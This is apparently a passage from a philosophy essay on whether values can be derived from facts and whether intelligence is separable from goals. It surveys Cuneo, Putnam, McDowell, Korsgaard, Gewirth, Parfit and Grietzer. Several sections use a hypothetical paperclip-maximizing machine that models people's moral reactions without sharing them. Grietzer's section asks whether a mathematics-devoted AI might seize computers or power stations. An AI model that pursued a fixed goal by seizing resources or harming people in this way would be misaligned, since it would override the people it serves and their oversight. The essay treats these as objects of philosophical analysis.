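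### Cuneo's argument from epistemic facts

Terence Cuneo tried to connect the two kinds of value more tightly in *The Normative Web* (2007). An epistemic fact, in his sense, is a fact about what people ought to believe or have reason to believe. For example, a juror who has seen conclusive proof of an alibi ought to stop believing that the defendant is guilty. Cuneo argues:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
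2. There are epistemic facts.
3. Therefore there are moral facts.

Cuneo supports the first premise by arguing that the usual objections to moral facts apply to epistemic facts too. Critics find it strange that a moral fact could give people reasons regardless of what they want. But epistemic facts also do this, since the juror ought to give up her belief even if she would enjoy keeping it. He supports the second premise by arguing that if there were no epistemic facts, nobody would have any reason to believe that there were none.

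Chris Heathwood rejects the first premise. He thinks the fact that a belief is reasonable for someone may be just the fact that it is likely given her evidence, which is an ordinary fact about probability. Moore's question whether some pleasant thing is good seems open, but it is much harder to make sense of someone who agrees that all her evidence makes rain very likely and then asks whether it is reasonable to expect rain. If Heathwood is right, a person can accept epistemic facts and reject moral ones. Cuneo's defenders can reply that how likely something is depends on which starting probabilities are reasonable, so Heathwood's account still depends on a value. Jonas Olson instead rejects the second premise. He thinks someone can consistently present an argument as sound without claiming that anyone has a reason to believe its conclusion.

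Even if Cuneo's argument succeeds, it establishes only moral realism, which is compatible with the separability claim. To threaten that claim, Cuneo would have to show that an agent who responds to epistemic facts must also respond to moral facts, but a juror may weigh evidence scrupulously and still be cruel to her neighbours.

### The word "cruel"

Putnam's main examples are thick concepts, and he discusses "cruel" at length. If a friend asks about your child's teacher and you say "he is very cruel", you have criticized him both as a teacher and as a man, without adding that cruelty is bad. But a historian may write that a king's cruelties provoked several rebellions, and there the word helps explain the rebellions. Carnap would have asked whether "cruel" was an observation term, like "blue", or a theoretical term, like "charge". It is neither, because there is no simple test for cruelty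 and no scientific theory introduces the term.

Someone who accepts the claim about content has to say what is left of "cruel" without the disapproval. Hare seems to have thought it was something like causing deep suffering. Putnam gives two counterexamples. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. A man who debauches a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel, even if she never feels obvious pain.

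Elstein and Hurka think a better definition can handle both cases (*From Thick to Thin*, 2009). Cruelty depends on a person's motives, so they first add that the cruel person wants the pain for its own sake or is indifferent to it, which excludes the surgeons. They then replace "pain" with "evil", meaning anything bad for the victim, which covers the wasted talent. The description now includes an evaluation, because applying it requires judging what is bad for people. However, the only evaluative concepts it uses are thin ones like "good" and "bad", which give almost no information about what a thing is like. The judgement that an act is cruel still divides into parts, but removing the evaluation no longer leaves a description that picks out the same acts.

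Hare treated "rude" differently, as a plain description. He cited a boy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. When the teacher said this was rude, the boy grinned and agreed. Hare concluded that people can call an act rude without condemning it. Putnam replies that the boy may have thought that rudeness counts against an act but that his classmate deserved it. It makes sense to point out that rudeness is sometimes right, whereas nobody needs to be told that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

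Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept", accepted that "Peter is cruel" can be true, but only from the perspective of some social world. He thought a finished physics, by contrast, would describe the world as it is from no perspective. Putnam objects that, by this standard, "grass is green" is also true only from a perspective. Williams's contrast therefore separates physics from almost everything else people say, rather than facts from values.

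### McDowell's outsider

McDowell, whose view of how a kind person is moved to act came up earlier, also gave the best-known argument that thick concepts resist division. Suppose the members of a strict religious community call certain dances, jokes and clothes lewd. An outsider who sees no point in their sexual morality writes down everything they have called lewd, and then a new dance arrives from abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs McDowell's reasoning, which for this case runs as follows:

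1. If "lewd" divides into a description that covers exactly the lewd things and a separate evaluation, the outsider could learn the description alone and apply the word correctly to the new dance.
2. He could not do this without understanding what the members object to.
3. Therefore "lewd" does not divide in this way.

McDowell says only that the outsider must try to make sense of the members' disapproval, not that the outsider must share it.

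The second premise is most plausible if thick concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things they cover have no real similarity apart from an evaluative one. The concept of water is not shapeless, since all samples of water are H₂O. Nobody has said what all the ways of being cruel have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty. This failure is some evidence for shapelessness, but chemists once couldn't say what all samples of water had in common either. The premise also rests on an intuition about an imaginary outsider, and not everyone shares that intuition.

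Simon Blackburn accepts that the things a thick word covers might have nothing in common except the reaction they produce. He compares them with things people find funny. A pun and a pompous man slipping on ice may share no feature that would help a humourless observer predict the next laugh, but it does not follow that people who laugh are detecting a special property of funniness. He also points out that the attitude a word expresses can change. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to entertain guests. And he thinks moral criticism requires people to separate the description from the attitude. When men call adult women "cute", he says, they admire an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and to object to this one must be able to identify the appearance without admiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the objection needs only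 a rough description of the appearance, which McDowell's supporters can allow.

Elstein and Hurka accept McDowell's second premise and reject the first, because a word can combine a description with an evaluation even if the description does not determine what the word applies to. On their account, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good because of some unspecified feature of how it shares things out. One speaker may think that the feature is equality, and another that it is reward according to merit. An outsider who knows only that the word applies to distributions cannot predict which ones either speaker will call just, because he also needs to know which ones that speaker thinks good.

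Elstein and Hurka again put an evaluation inside the description when they analyze virtues. Integrity involves sticking to an important goal despite temptation, so a man who goes on collecting beer mats while the Nazis rise to power around him does not show integrity. A critic might say that people can recognize the right sort of importance only if they already understand integrity. Elstein and Hurka reply with the example of the Spartans who died at Thermopylae. Greek civilization was worth preserving even when nobody was threatening it, and this helps to explain why the Spartans' stand was courageous, rather than the other way round.

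Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, doubts that thick words evaluate as part of their meaning. Someone who rejects the morality behind the word "chaste" will be reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. If "Isolde is chaste" stated that her restraint was good, he could deny it or ask about it without endorsing that praise. Väyrynen concludes that the praise is a background assumption that speakers normally take for granted. It is stronger than a hint, which speakers can withdraw, as in "I have to work, but I may still come to the party." Saying "taking the last piece of cake was selfish, but I don't mean that it was bad in any way" sounds wrong.

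Brent Kyle explains the reluctance differently. Saying that Isolde isn't chaste usually suggests that she is unchaste, and someone who dislikes the word won't want to suggest that either. If Väyrynen is nevertheless right, someone who calls a remark cruel states a description and assumes an evaluation, which is close to what the claim about content requires. But his theory is about what words mean, and the outsider would still have to work out what the community will call lewd.

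McDowell's argument therefore defeats only the simplest version of the claim about content, in which a neutral description picks out exactly the right acts and the speaker then adds approval or disapproval. It does not defeat more complicated versions, such as Elstein and Hurka's, in which people must understand evaluations to apply the word.

### Good captains and good wolves

Other philosophers have used the meanings of words against the claim about inference. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that if a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it follows that the remark is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common reply is that the same reasoning would show that if a dance is an overt sexual display, it is lewd and therefore in some way bad. Yet many people can agree that the dance is an overt sexual display and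 refuse to condemn it without contradicting themselves.

Functional concepts seem to offer a safer way to derive values from facts. These are concepts of things with a purpose or role, such as watches and sea captains. Arthur Prior pointed out that if a man is a sea captain, he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. By Pigden's test, the "ought" in this conclusion is vacuous, since it follows just as well that he hates whatever every sea captain hates. Alasdair MacIntyre used Prior's example in *After Virtue* (1981), but he also gave a stronger one. Anyone who knows what watches are for can conclude that a watch is bad if it keeps very poor time and is too heavy to carry comfortably.

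MacIntyre thought that moral philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle treated "human being" as a functional concept too. To be a human being was to fill roles, such as parent, citizen or soldier, and each role had a purpose. People who thought this way could reason from what a person was to what that person ought to do. According to MacIntyre, the gap between "is" and "ought" seemed unbridgeable only after people stopped thinking of themselves that way.

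Foot later argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that living things don't need a role for such judgements to apply to them. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is also defective, because wolves live by hunting together. Foot thought that human beings need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect of will that is of the same general kind.

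McDowell raised a difficulty by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf can agree that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why *he* should join in, when he could doze and take a share of the meat. What is good for wolves in general does not answer his question. Foot held that acting on good reasons is part of being a good human being, so it makes no sense to ask for a further reason to act well. This reply works only if facts about human life settle what counts as a good reason for each person, which a follower of Hume would deny.

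The appeal to kinds offers even less hope of making a machine good. If engineers build a machine to make paperclips, it is good of its kind when it makes them well. If they build it to nurse the sick and it makes paperclips instead, it is a bad nursing machine, but it might know this and still have no interest in being a good one.

### Understanding without caring

Suppose a machine wants only paperclips but needs a town council's permission to open a factory. It must predict that the councillors will turn against a manager who makes a cruel remark to a widow at a public meeting. People often use evaluative words like "cruel" to explain events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the examples that honesty engenders trust and that people are starving because of the selfishness of others. If McDowell is right, the machine cannot recognize cruel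 remarks from a neutral description of them and has to understand what people object to. The question is whether it could understand this and still care only about paperclips.

McDowell and Putnam both concede much of what a defender of separability needs. McDowell allows that the outsider need not share the community's attitude, and Putnam says that someone may know that an act is cruel, or even evil, and have no motive to refrain from it. A practised bully often knows better than a kind person which remark will hurt most, and someone who has left a strict church can usually still tell what the congregation would call blasphemous. Elstein and Hurka's account explains how this is possible. Predicting how a community uses a word requires knowing what its members think good or bad, which is a fact about the members. Even shapelessness would not prevent a machine from learning how the word is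 used. If lewd dances had nothing in common except the reaction they cause, a machine that could model that reaction accurately would still know which dances people would call lewd.

The argument against this gap between understanding and caring is that the people in these examples already care about something. The bully minds when someone humiliates him, and the former believer once shared the congregation's outlook. Putnam claims that a person who had never shared the relevant ethical point of view could not acquire a thick concept at all, and that using the concept well requires a continuing ability to identify with that point of view, at least in imagination. If he is right, a machine that had only ever wanted paperclips could not acquire such a concept.

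Feelings may also help people apply words like "cowardly" and "cruel". *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology* discusses Bernard Williams's example of a remark about a man who broke an agreement out of fear. Restating the remark to say that he broke the agreement through fear and that this was bad keeps the disapproval but loses what Williams called the "moral overtones". If contempt helps people see that an unfamiliar act is cowardly, and horror helps them see that one is cruel, a machine without such feelings might copy their past judgements but go wrong in new situations, where a planner most needs to be right.

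This shows at most that the machine needs something that functions like those feelings, not that this thing must set the machine's goals. A chess player works out what her opponent will find threatening by looking at the board from his side, but she still wants him to lose. A machine might similarly have a part that reacts to a remark as a councillor would, and use that reaction only to predict the councillor's. Putnam's phrase "at least in imagination" seems to allow for this. His claim that one must have shared the outlook at some point is stricter, but a machine could share the outlook and later lose it, as the former believer did. And a machine that mined iron on an uninhabited planet would not need to predict anyone's moral reactions.

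A critic can still argue that the imagined reactions would influence the machine's own goals. Hume's account of sympathy suggests that this happens in human beings. But sympathy sometimes fails even in them, since swindlers can spend years learning how trusting people think and keep robbing them.

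## Whether means-end reasoning can stand alone

A swindler who wants a widow's savings and knows he can get them only by winning her trust must either try to win it or give up his plan. Most philosophers think reason requires at least this much of him, and instrumentalists hold that it requires nothing else. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, coherence between means and ends is still a standard example of a rational requirement, although many philosophers reject the view that people reason only about means.

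Korsgaard doubts that reason can govern means without also governing ends. If she is right, the skill at planning that Bostrom calls intelligence might commit an agent to standards for its goals.

### Korsgaard's argument

Instrumentalists often take for granted the requirement to take the means to one's ends, because people generally do so. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, objects that this turns a requirement into a prediction. On that reading, "you ought to see a dentist" would mean only that you would go if you understood what going would do for you, much as we say that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. We might also predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticized, but nobody would infer that reason requires them to.

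Korsgaard concludes that people can be required to follow a principle only if they are able to break it. Someone breaks the requirement to take the means to her ends only if she knows what her end requires, keeps the end, and still does not act. Finlay reports Korsgaard's example of a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the moment comes. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has only made a mistake about the facts. Her action makes sense given what she believes, so she does not break the requirement.

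An instrumentalist who thinks this woman failed has to say what her end was when she walked away. If a person's end is whatever she wants most at the time, her end was to escape, and walking away was a good means to it. On that definition, nobody knowingly fails to take the means to her end. But if riding was still her end although she most wanted to flee, something other than the strength of her desires must have made it so. Korsgaard thinks this was the woman's decision to ride, which had some authority over her even when she was terrified. If she ought to have stood by that decision, then she was under a requirement about an end. This is why *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes that the principle of taking the means "cannot stand alone".

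*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* traces the authority of the instrumental principle to the agent's autonomy, her capacity to govern herself. It does not follow that any particular end, such as riding a roller coaster, is worth pursuing, and a machine that had committed itself to making paperclips might treat that commitment as binding in the same way. Korsgaard also argues that people who treat their own decisions as binding must respect other people. Without that further argument, the argument about means requires an agent to stand by some ends but doesn't determine which.

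Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, doubts that people always give an end even this much authority when they choose it. On the first warm day of the summer term, a lecturer may go to the beach instead of teaching his class, without believing that the pleasure of swimming gives him any reason to skip the class. An embittered person may do something because it is bad. People can also be very skilled at putting off work that they think worthwhile. Wallace calls this skill in pursuing ends that one does not endorse "cleverness", a word he takes from translations of Aristotle.

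The separability claim requires only that an agent be clever at achieving its ends. Suppose a machine always takes the best means it knows of to making paperclips. Korsgaard could say that the machine isn't following a principle, because it cannot break one. She distinguishes drawing a conclusion from merely being caused to believe it, and the machine might only ever be caused to act. But it would still buy the wire and build the factory. Her argument is about what could make it correct for an agent to take the means to its ends, and it leaves open whether something might take them expertly without being subject to any such requirement.

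### Three replies

James Dreier defended the instrumental requirement as basic in a 1997 essay on Humean doubts about morality. He argues that Humeans cannot explain the requirement by saying that people want to take the means to their ends. The earlier example of the man who wants to catch the 8:10 train but stays on the sofa shows why. If a friend could give him an extra desire, to be someone who takes the means to his ends, he would know that getting up would satisfy that desire too. But if he lacked the ability to move from ends to means, he would still lie there, with two unsatisfied desires instead of one.

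The argument follows a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles keeps adding, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows, and the tortoise accepts each addition but still does not draw the conclusion. At some point the tortoise has to make an inference, and adding premises cannot replace that step. Dreier thinks moving from ends to means has the same role in practical reasoning.

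This gives Humeans an answer to an objection that Finlay describes. Rationalists say that anyone who accepts one requirement that doesn't depend on desires has no principled ground for rejecting others, such as Kant's categorical imperative. Dreier can say that the requirement about means is special because without it no consideration could give anyone a reason to do anything. Kindness is different, since an unkind man can still act for reasons. A critic may reply that the man on the sofa lacks an ability, and that needing an ability is different from being subject to a requirement. Either way, a planner with strange goals already has what the man on the sofa lacks.

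John Broome answers Korsgaard by changing what the requirement applies to. Finlay gives an example that shows why this helps. A man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, and the only way he can get one is to steal it. There are two ways to state what reason requires of him:

- If he intends to give her the ring and believes he must steal it to do so, then he ought to intend to steal it.
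- He ought to make the following true: if he intends to give her the ring and believes he must steal it to do so, he intends to steal it.

According to the first formulation, the man ought to become a thief. According to the second, Broome's, he can also comply by giving up on the ring. The requirement is to be consistent, like the requirement not to believe both that the shop is open and that it is shut, which a person can meet by dropping either belief.

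Broome's version avoids what philosophers call bootstrapping. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) explains that if intending an end gave people a reason to take the means, they could create reasons at will for things they had no reason to do. The man could make theft reasonable just by deciding to get the ring. Papineau (1999) had assumed that "A ought to X" follows, in some non-moral sense, from the facts that A wants Y and that X is necessary for Y. Broome persuaded him that it doesn't follow, because the "ought" never detaches from the condition. This also limits one apparent exception to Hume's Law, the "ought" used in advice about how to get what one wants.

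If Broome is right, the end needs no authority, so Korsgaard's argument loses the step that leads from means to ends. But consistency can be easy to achieve. Finlay mentions Mark Schroeder's observation that the man could also comply by ceasing to believe that theft is necessary, perhaps by talking himself into thinking that the jeweller gives rings away. Broome also has to say why consistency matters when the end is worthless, as it would be if the man intended to count the bricks in his street every day until he died. A machine whose only end is making paperclips can fully meet Broome's requirement, which concerns whether its intentions fit together and not what they are for.

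*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* also argues, in defence of Kant, that there can be instrumental norms without moral ones. It treats the question of which means would achieve an end as theoretical, since the answer states a fact.

Finlay goes further than Dreier and Broome and denies that reason requires anyone to take the means to their ends. He sets two tests for such a requirement: people must be able to break it, as Korsgaard and Kant also thought, but not to challenge it intelligibly. A requirement to pursue whatever one desires fails the second test. Someone who values world peace, but believes that only killing half the world's population could bring it about, can reasonably go on valuing peace and do nothing. After several such corrections, he arrives at a version close to Broome's, that if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary, you ought to intend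 the means or stop intending the end.

Finlay accepts that this sounds undeniable, and he thinks this is because no one can break it. To intend an end is to intend to do what is necessary to bring it about. If a man intends to spot a kitten on a dark floor, and believes he must turn on the light to do so, then he intends to turn on the light. He does not intend to startle the fish, though he knows the light will do that too. The supposed requirement therefore describes what it is to have an intention.

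The obvious counterexamples are people with weak wills. Finlay considers a smoker who resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and then lights a cigarette. Finlay can't imagine that the smoker, as he lights it, still intends never to smoke again. Perhaps the smoker has abandoned his resolution in disgust, or now aims to quit after this cigarette. The woman at the roller coaster is likewise no longer resolved to ride, however much she may wish she were.

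This diagnosis is plausible for the smoker, but Finlay can give it whenever someone fails to take a means, so it is hard to test. Joseph Raz suggested that guilt and inner conflict are signs that a person still has the end. Finlay replies that people also feel guilty about ends they merely wish they had adopted. He has more trouble with forgotten intentions. If a woman means to post a letter but walks past the postbox because she is furious with a colleague, it is natural to say she intended to post it the whole time. Finlay suggests that her memory may have failed, or that she did not really have the intention at that moment.

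He keeps the word "ought" but ties it to particular ends. Someone watching a crime documentary may say that the murderer should have used a gun. She is judging the choice from the murderer's point of view, not recommending murder or reporting a command of reason. Hubin defends instrumentalism along similar lines in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001). Critics say that instrumentalism either recommends nothing or depends on an unstated principle that isn't instrumental. Hubin answers that instrumentalists assess actions from the agent's own perspective and do not claim to say what to do independently of any perspective.

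Finlay's argument would rule out the machine from the discussion of Hume that wants paperclips above everything, knows how to make them, and never makes any. If Finlay is right, that machine might long for paperclips but could not intend to make them. The machine that starts work at once is consistent with his view, but it isn't obeying a means-end requirement, because he holds that there is none.

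### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

Constitutivists think that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Korsgaard compares these norms with the rules of English grammar. People make grammatical mistakes, but someone who wasn't guided by the rules at all would not be speaking English. Similarly, she thinks someone who took no steps towards an end would only be wishing for it. Constitutivists hope that the nature of action also supports norms beyond the requirement to take the means to one's ends.

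Alan Gewirth made the most ambitious attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He tried to show that every agent contradicts itself unless it respects the freedom and well-being of others. His argument is about what each agent must accept from its own point of view. Suppose the agent is a robber who plans to empty a shopkeeper's till. Gewirth thinks the robber must accept each of these statements in turn:

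1. I am acting voluntarily for a purpose, which is to get the money.
2. My purpose is good.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. I have a right to freedom and well-being, so others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every agent with purposes has the same right.

"Good" in the second statement need only mean that the robber thinks the money is worth getting, not that it is morally good. The third follows because he could not pursue this or any other purpose if he were locked up or badly injured. The last two rest on a principle of consistency. If being an agent is enough to give the robber a right, then the shopkeeper, who is also an agent, has the same right, which the robber is about to violate.

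Most critics attack the step from the fourth statement to the fifth, where "I must have this" becomes "others must let me have it". Gewirth argues that if the robber rejected the fifth statement, he would have to accept that others may take away his freedom, and therefore that he may be without it. This seems to contradict his view that he must have it.

But the two statements use different standards. "I must have freedom" is about what the robber's plans require, and "others may take it away" is about what other people have a duty not to do. A goalkeeper must keep the ball out for her team to win, but she doesn't think the striker ought to shoot wide. Likewise, the robber can fight to keep his freedom without thinking the police are wrong to try to arrest him.

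Gewirth could weaken the fifth statement to the claim that, from the robber's point of view, others ought not to interfere. This makes the step from the fourth statement easier to accept, but it also weakens the last statement, which becomes the claim that, from each agent's point of view, others ought not to interfere with that agent. The robber can accept that the shopkeeper has good reason to want to be left alone and still take the money. Deryck Beyleveld replied to dozens of objections to Gewirth in a 1991 book, but most philosophers remain unconvinced that needing something commits a person to claiming a right to it.

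If Gewirth's argument did work, a paperclip-making machine that killed people would be contradicting itself. It would be a defective reasoner, but it could still plan well. A contradiction harms a plan when the planner relies on it, and this one would concern rights, which the machine need not consider when deciding where to put a factory. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer might not even reach the argument's second statement, because it has no opinion about whether paperclips are good. Gewirth could answer that something that does not regard its purposes as good is not an agent.

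### Enoch's "shmagent"

David Enoch asked in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) why anyone should mind failing to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents must have. If someone tells the robber that real agents respect rights, the robber can reply that he is happy to be a shmagent and keep stealing. To convince him, the constitutivist would need to show that he has a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, but the appeal to the nature of agency was supposed to make any further reason unnecessary.

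David Velleman and Luca Ferrero replied that nobody can ask this question from outside agency. On their view, someone who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons and preparing to act on them, which is what agents do. Chess is different, because a person can consider whether to play without already playing.

The reply shows that the robber cannot reason his way out of agency. Enoch answered in a later paper that this does not show why the norms of agency matter. A conscript may be unable to leave the army, but that doesn't give him a reason to be a good soldier. Finlay raises a related doubt about Korsgaard's claim that people who never follow principles do not really exist as agents. He asks why someone could not reasonably accept that kind of non-existence, since Buddhists and existentialists teach people to give up the idea of a self. He adds that if people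 cease to exist as agents only when they hardly ever take the means to their ends, they could safely ignore the requirement to do so on many occasions, just as they can sometimes skip brushing their teeth.

Constitutivists also face a dilemma about what agency requires. If it requires only pursuing ends by effective means, almost every planner is an agent, but it is hard to derive morality from that requirement. Adding respect for others as a requirement makes morality easy to derive, but then a brilliant planner who lacks that respect may not be an agent.

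The reply that only an agent can ask the question does not protect against such a planner, because the planner might never ask it. Proving that a machine is only a shmagent would not stop it from turning a city into paperclips. The constitutivist would need to show that a planner without the further aim must plan badly. Korsgaard comes closest to this when she says that principles hold a person together over time, since a machine that changed its aim every few minutes would finish nothing. But a fixed aim of making paperclips would also hold a machine's plans together.

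### Making a vague end specific

The arguments so far try to derive standards for ends from the requirement to take the means. Other philosophers think people plainly reason about ends already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* discusses whether the norms that bind agents allow them to reflect critically on their ends as well as on how to reach them. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson thought these norms do allow it.

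Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) against Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about means. Wiggins replied in the 1970s that the Greek phrase usually translated "means" covers anything that contributes to an end, including the parts that make it up. Most ends people care about, such as a good education or a happy retirement, are too vague to plan for until someone decides what they would consist of.

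Suppose a retired man decides to give his garden back to nature, for its own sake and not to save work. He stops mowing, and by the third summer brambles have covered everything and the butterflies have gone. He could conclude that he has succeeded, because nature has the garden, or he could cut back the brambles and dig a pond. Information about brambles will not settle the matter, because he has not yet decided what would count as success. After watching the thicket for a while, he decides he wants a garden where many wild species can live. He can plan for that end, and he buys a scythe to cut back the brambles.

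Suppose a man wants to give his garden back to nature and decides that this means having many wild species in it. Cutting the brambles is a means to having many species, but having many species is a way of giving the garden back to nature rather than a means to it. Richardson calls this specifying an end. The more specific end adds details such as what, where and how, and whatever satisfies it also satisfies the original end. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), he adds that a good specification fits well with the person's other ends. The man also wants to stay on good terms with his neighbour, whose lawn the brambles were invading, so a wild garden with a pond fits better than a thicket.

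An instrumentalist may say that the man wanted butterflies all along and has merely discovered this. Korsgaard rejects this general picture of deliberation in *The Myth of Egoism*. She says it mistakes practical reasoning, whose purpose is to work out what one ought to want, for a theoretical enquiry into one's own psychology. The man may have had a definite wish that he had not noticed, but he is at least as likely to have had no view about brambles until he saw some.

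*Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* argues that people can also revise their ends when they learn what the things they want are really like. For example, a young actor who wants both fame and a quiet life may discover that famous people are watched even when they buy milk. The dissertation also defends two other ways of reasoning about ends, one by attending to what gives us pleasure and the other through love or friendship.

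These accounts show that instrumentalists describe human deliberation too narrowly. They may even show that a powerful planner needs some ability to interpret its goals. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would first have to decide whether to count clips that are too small to hold paper or that break when used. But by Richardson's definition, any specification of this goal will still be a way of making paperclips. His test of fit can change people's ends because they have many that conflict, but a machine with only one end has no others for it to fit with.

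If reasoning well includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, it is fair to call such a machine a poor reasoner about ends, because it never asks this about making paperclips. It doesn't follow that the machine could not exist, or that it would be worse at getting paperclips made.

### Practices without a final goal

Even after an end is specified, it remains distinct from the means to it. Peli Grietzer denies that ends and means are strictly distinct in much of what people do. In his 2026 essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, he argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. He thinks people make their actions fit practices such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice, in his sense, includes standards for judging actions, and actions that do well by those standards tend to lead to more that do.

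Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's writing on what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many qualities, such as elegance, rigour and usefulness, and observes that work with one tends to lead to work with the others. The best work also belongs to a larger story and generates further good mathematics. Mathematicians sometimes feel that a result is "on to something" before they can say what.

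Someone who thinks in terms of final goals will ask which of these things mathematicians value for its own sake. Perhaps they value elegant proofs and strong theorems, and a feeling for promising work is just a reliable means to them. On this view, finding that the feeling leads to good theorems is a reason to doubt that it has any value of its own. Grietzer instead thinks that the way these qualities support one another is evidence that mathematicians have found something worth caring about. Physicists reason similarly when they defend quantum physics by pointing to the technology that came from it, without meaning that the technology is all that makes it worthwhile.

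Grietzer compares good mathematics with health. A healthy tiger tends to still be a healthy tiger five minutes later because its body maintains itself. An animal without this tendency would not be healthy, but the tendency does not define a healthy tiger, since healthy humans have it too. In the same way, a mathematician promotes good mathematics by doing good mathematics. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly", and he applies it to morality too. A person who cares about kindness promotes it kindly, and would not bully people into being kind.

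This describes convincingly how many people work and explains why they find "what is it all for?" so hard to answer, but it is less convincing as an argument that they have no goals. Grietzer concedes that one may be able to split Tao's account into a utility function over mathematical achievements and a theory about what causes them, though he calls the result artificial and misleading. If the split is possible, a machine could presumably work that way, even if no mathematician does.

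Grietzer allows that agents which maximize a goal "may well be a natural type of agent", although his essay's title suggests that he rejects the orthogonality thesis. He claims that agents devoted to practices are a natural type too. His claim is about which minds are stable and easy to produce, whereas Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which are possible. Grietzer might still show that a maximizer would be at a disadvantage in some fields. A machine that valued only the number of theorems it had proved might produce thousands of dull ones and miss the idea that would have led to better work. But a machine that wanted theorems in order to make more paperclips could learn which ideas mathematicians find promising and pursue those, just as an ambitious student studies her examiner's taste.

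A related question is whether an agent devoted to a practice would be safe. Grietzer asks whether an AI system that loved mathematics might take over the planet to get more computers for it. He thinks mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude this, since seizing power stations is not mathematics, but he admits that the issue is complicated. Mathematicians need computers, offices and money, and someone has to get them. He suggests pairing mathematics with a separate practice of supporting it, but recognizes that a system devoted to supporting one group of people might harm others.

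Cruel practices can also have the structure Grietzer describes. At some boarding schools, older boys have tormented the new ones for generations, and the victims have grown up to torment later arrivals. The boys had their own standards of wit and daring, and tormenting well by those standards led to more tormenting. Grietzer could reply that such a tradition lasts only as long as the school that shelters it, while kindness can spread almost anywhere. That might make cruel practices rarer or more fragile, but some have lasted for centuries.

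## Whether an ultimate end can be irrational, and whether moral knowledge would move an agent

The boys in such a tradition can plan their cruelties well, and their aims may be perfectly consistent with one another. Most people would still say that something is wrong with what they want. Hume could call their desires vicious, but not contrary to reason. Derek Parfit thought that reason can condemn some ultimate ends. His best-known example is a preference that hurts only the man who has it.

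### Future-Tuesday Indifference

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a man who cares greatly about how pleasant or painful his future will be. He cares equally about all of it, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonizing operation next Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows all along that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar.

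The man is consistent and has no false beliefs, so Hume would find nothing unreasonable in his preference. Parfit thinks it is irrational because the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. The fact that the agony will come on a Tuesday is not a reason to prefer it.

In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared this man with people who put off an ordeal even though waiting will make it worse. The delay won't make the pain any less painful when it comes, or any less theirs. But Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that common sense approves of some attitudes to time and not others, and that it is surprisingly difficult to say why. Most people would rather have had a long, painful operation yesterday than face a short one tomorrow, though yesterday's pain was just as painful and just as much theirs. If that preference is reasonable, Parfit needs another reason to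 object to the man's view of Tuesdays. He could say that past and future really differ, whereas Tuesday is only a label. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and a follower of Hume denies that such judgements come from reason.

Parfit's wider target was subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons depend on what the person wants. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out what he calls the Agony Argument: everyone has a reason now to avoid agony later, subjectivists cannot account for this reason, and so subjectivism is false. Sobel accepts that everyone has such a reason. A subjectivist who agrees must explain it by the person's desires, and could point to the man's strong desire next Tuesday for the pain to stop. If future desires can give him reasons now, he has a reason to choose Wednesday. This answer would not cover someone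 who remained indifferent to the pain while it lasted.

### Street's defence

Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper. Richard Chappell's blog post in reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes two ways she fills in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's original, so he arranges the operation on Monday and tries to cancel it on Tuesday. It is almost as if another person took over his body every Tuesday, and his choice may seem wrong partly because one of them is making the other suffer.

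In the other version, the man is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. Every Tuesday he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might while holding hot coals. Because pain does not make him suffer then, it seems sensible for him to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays.

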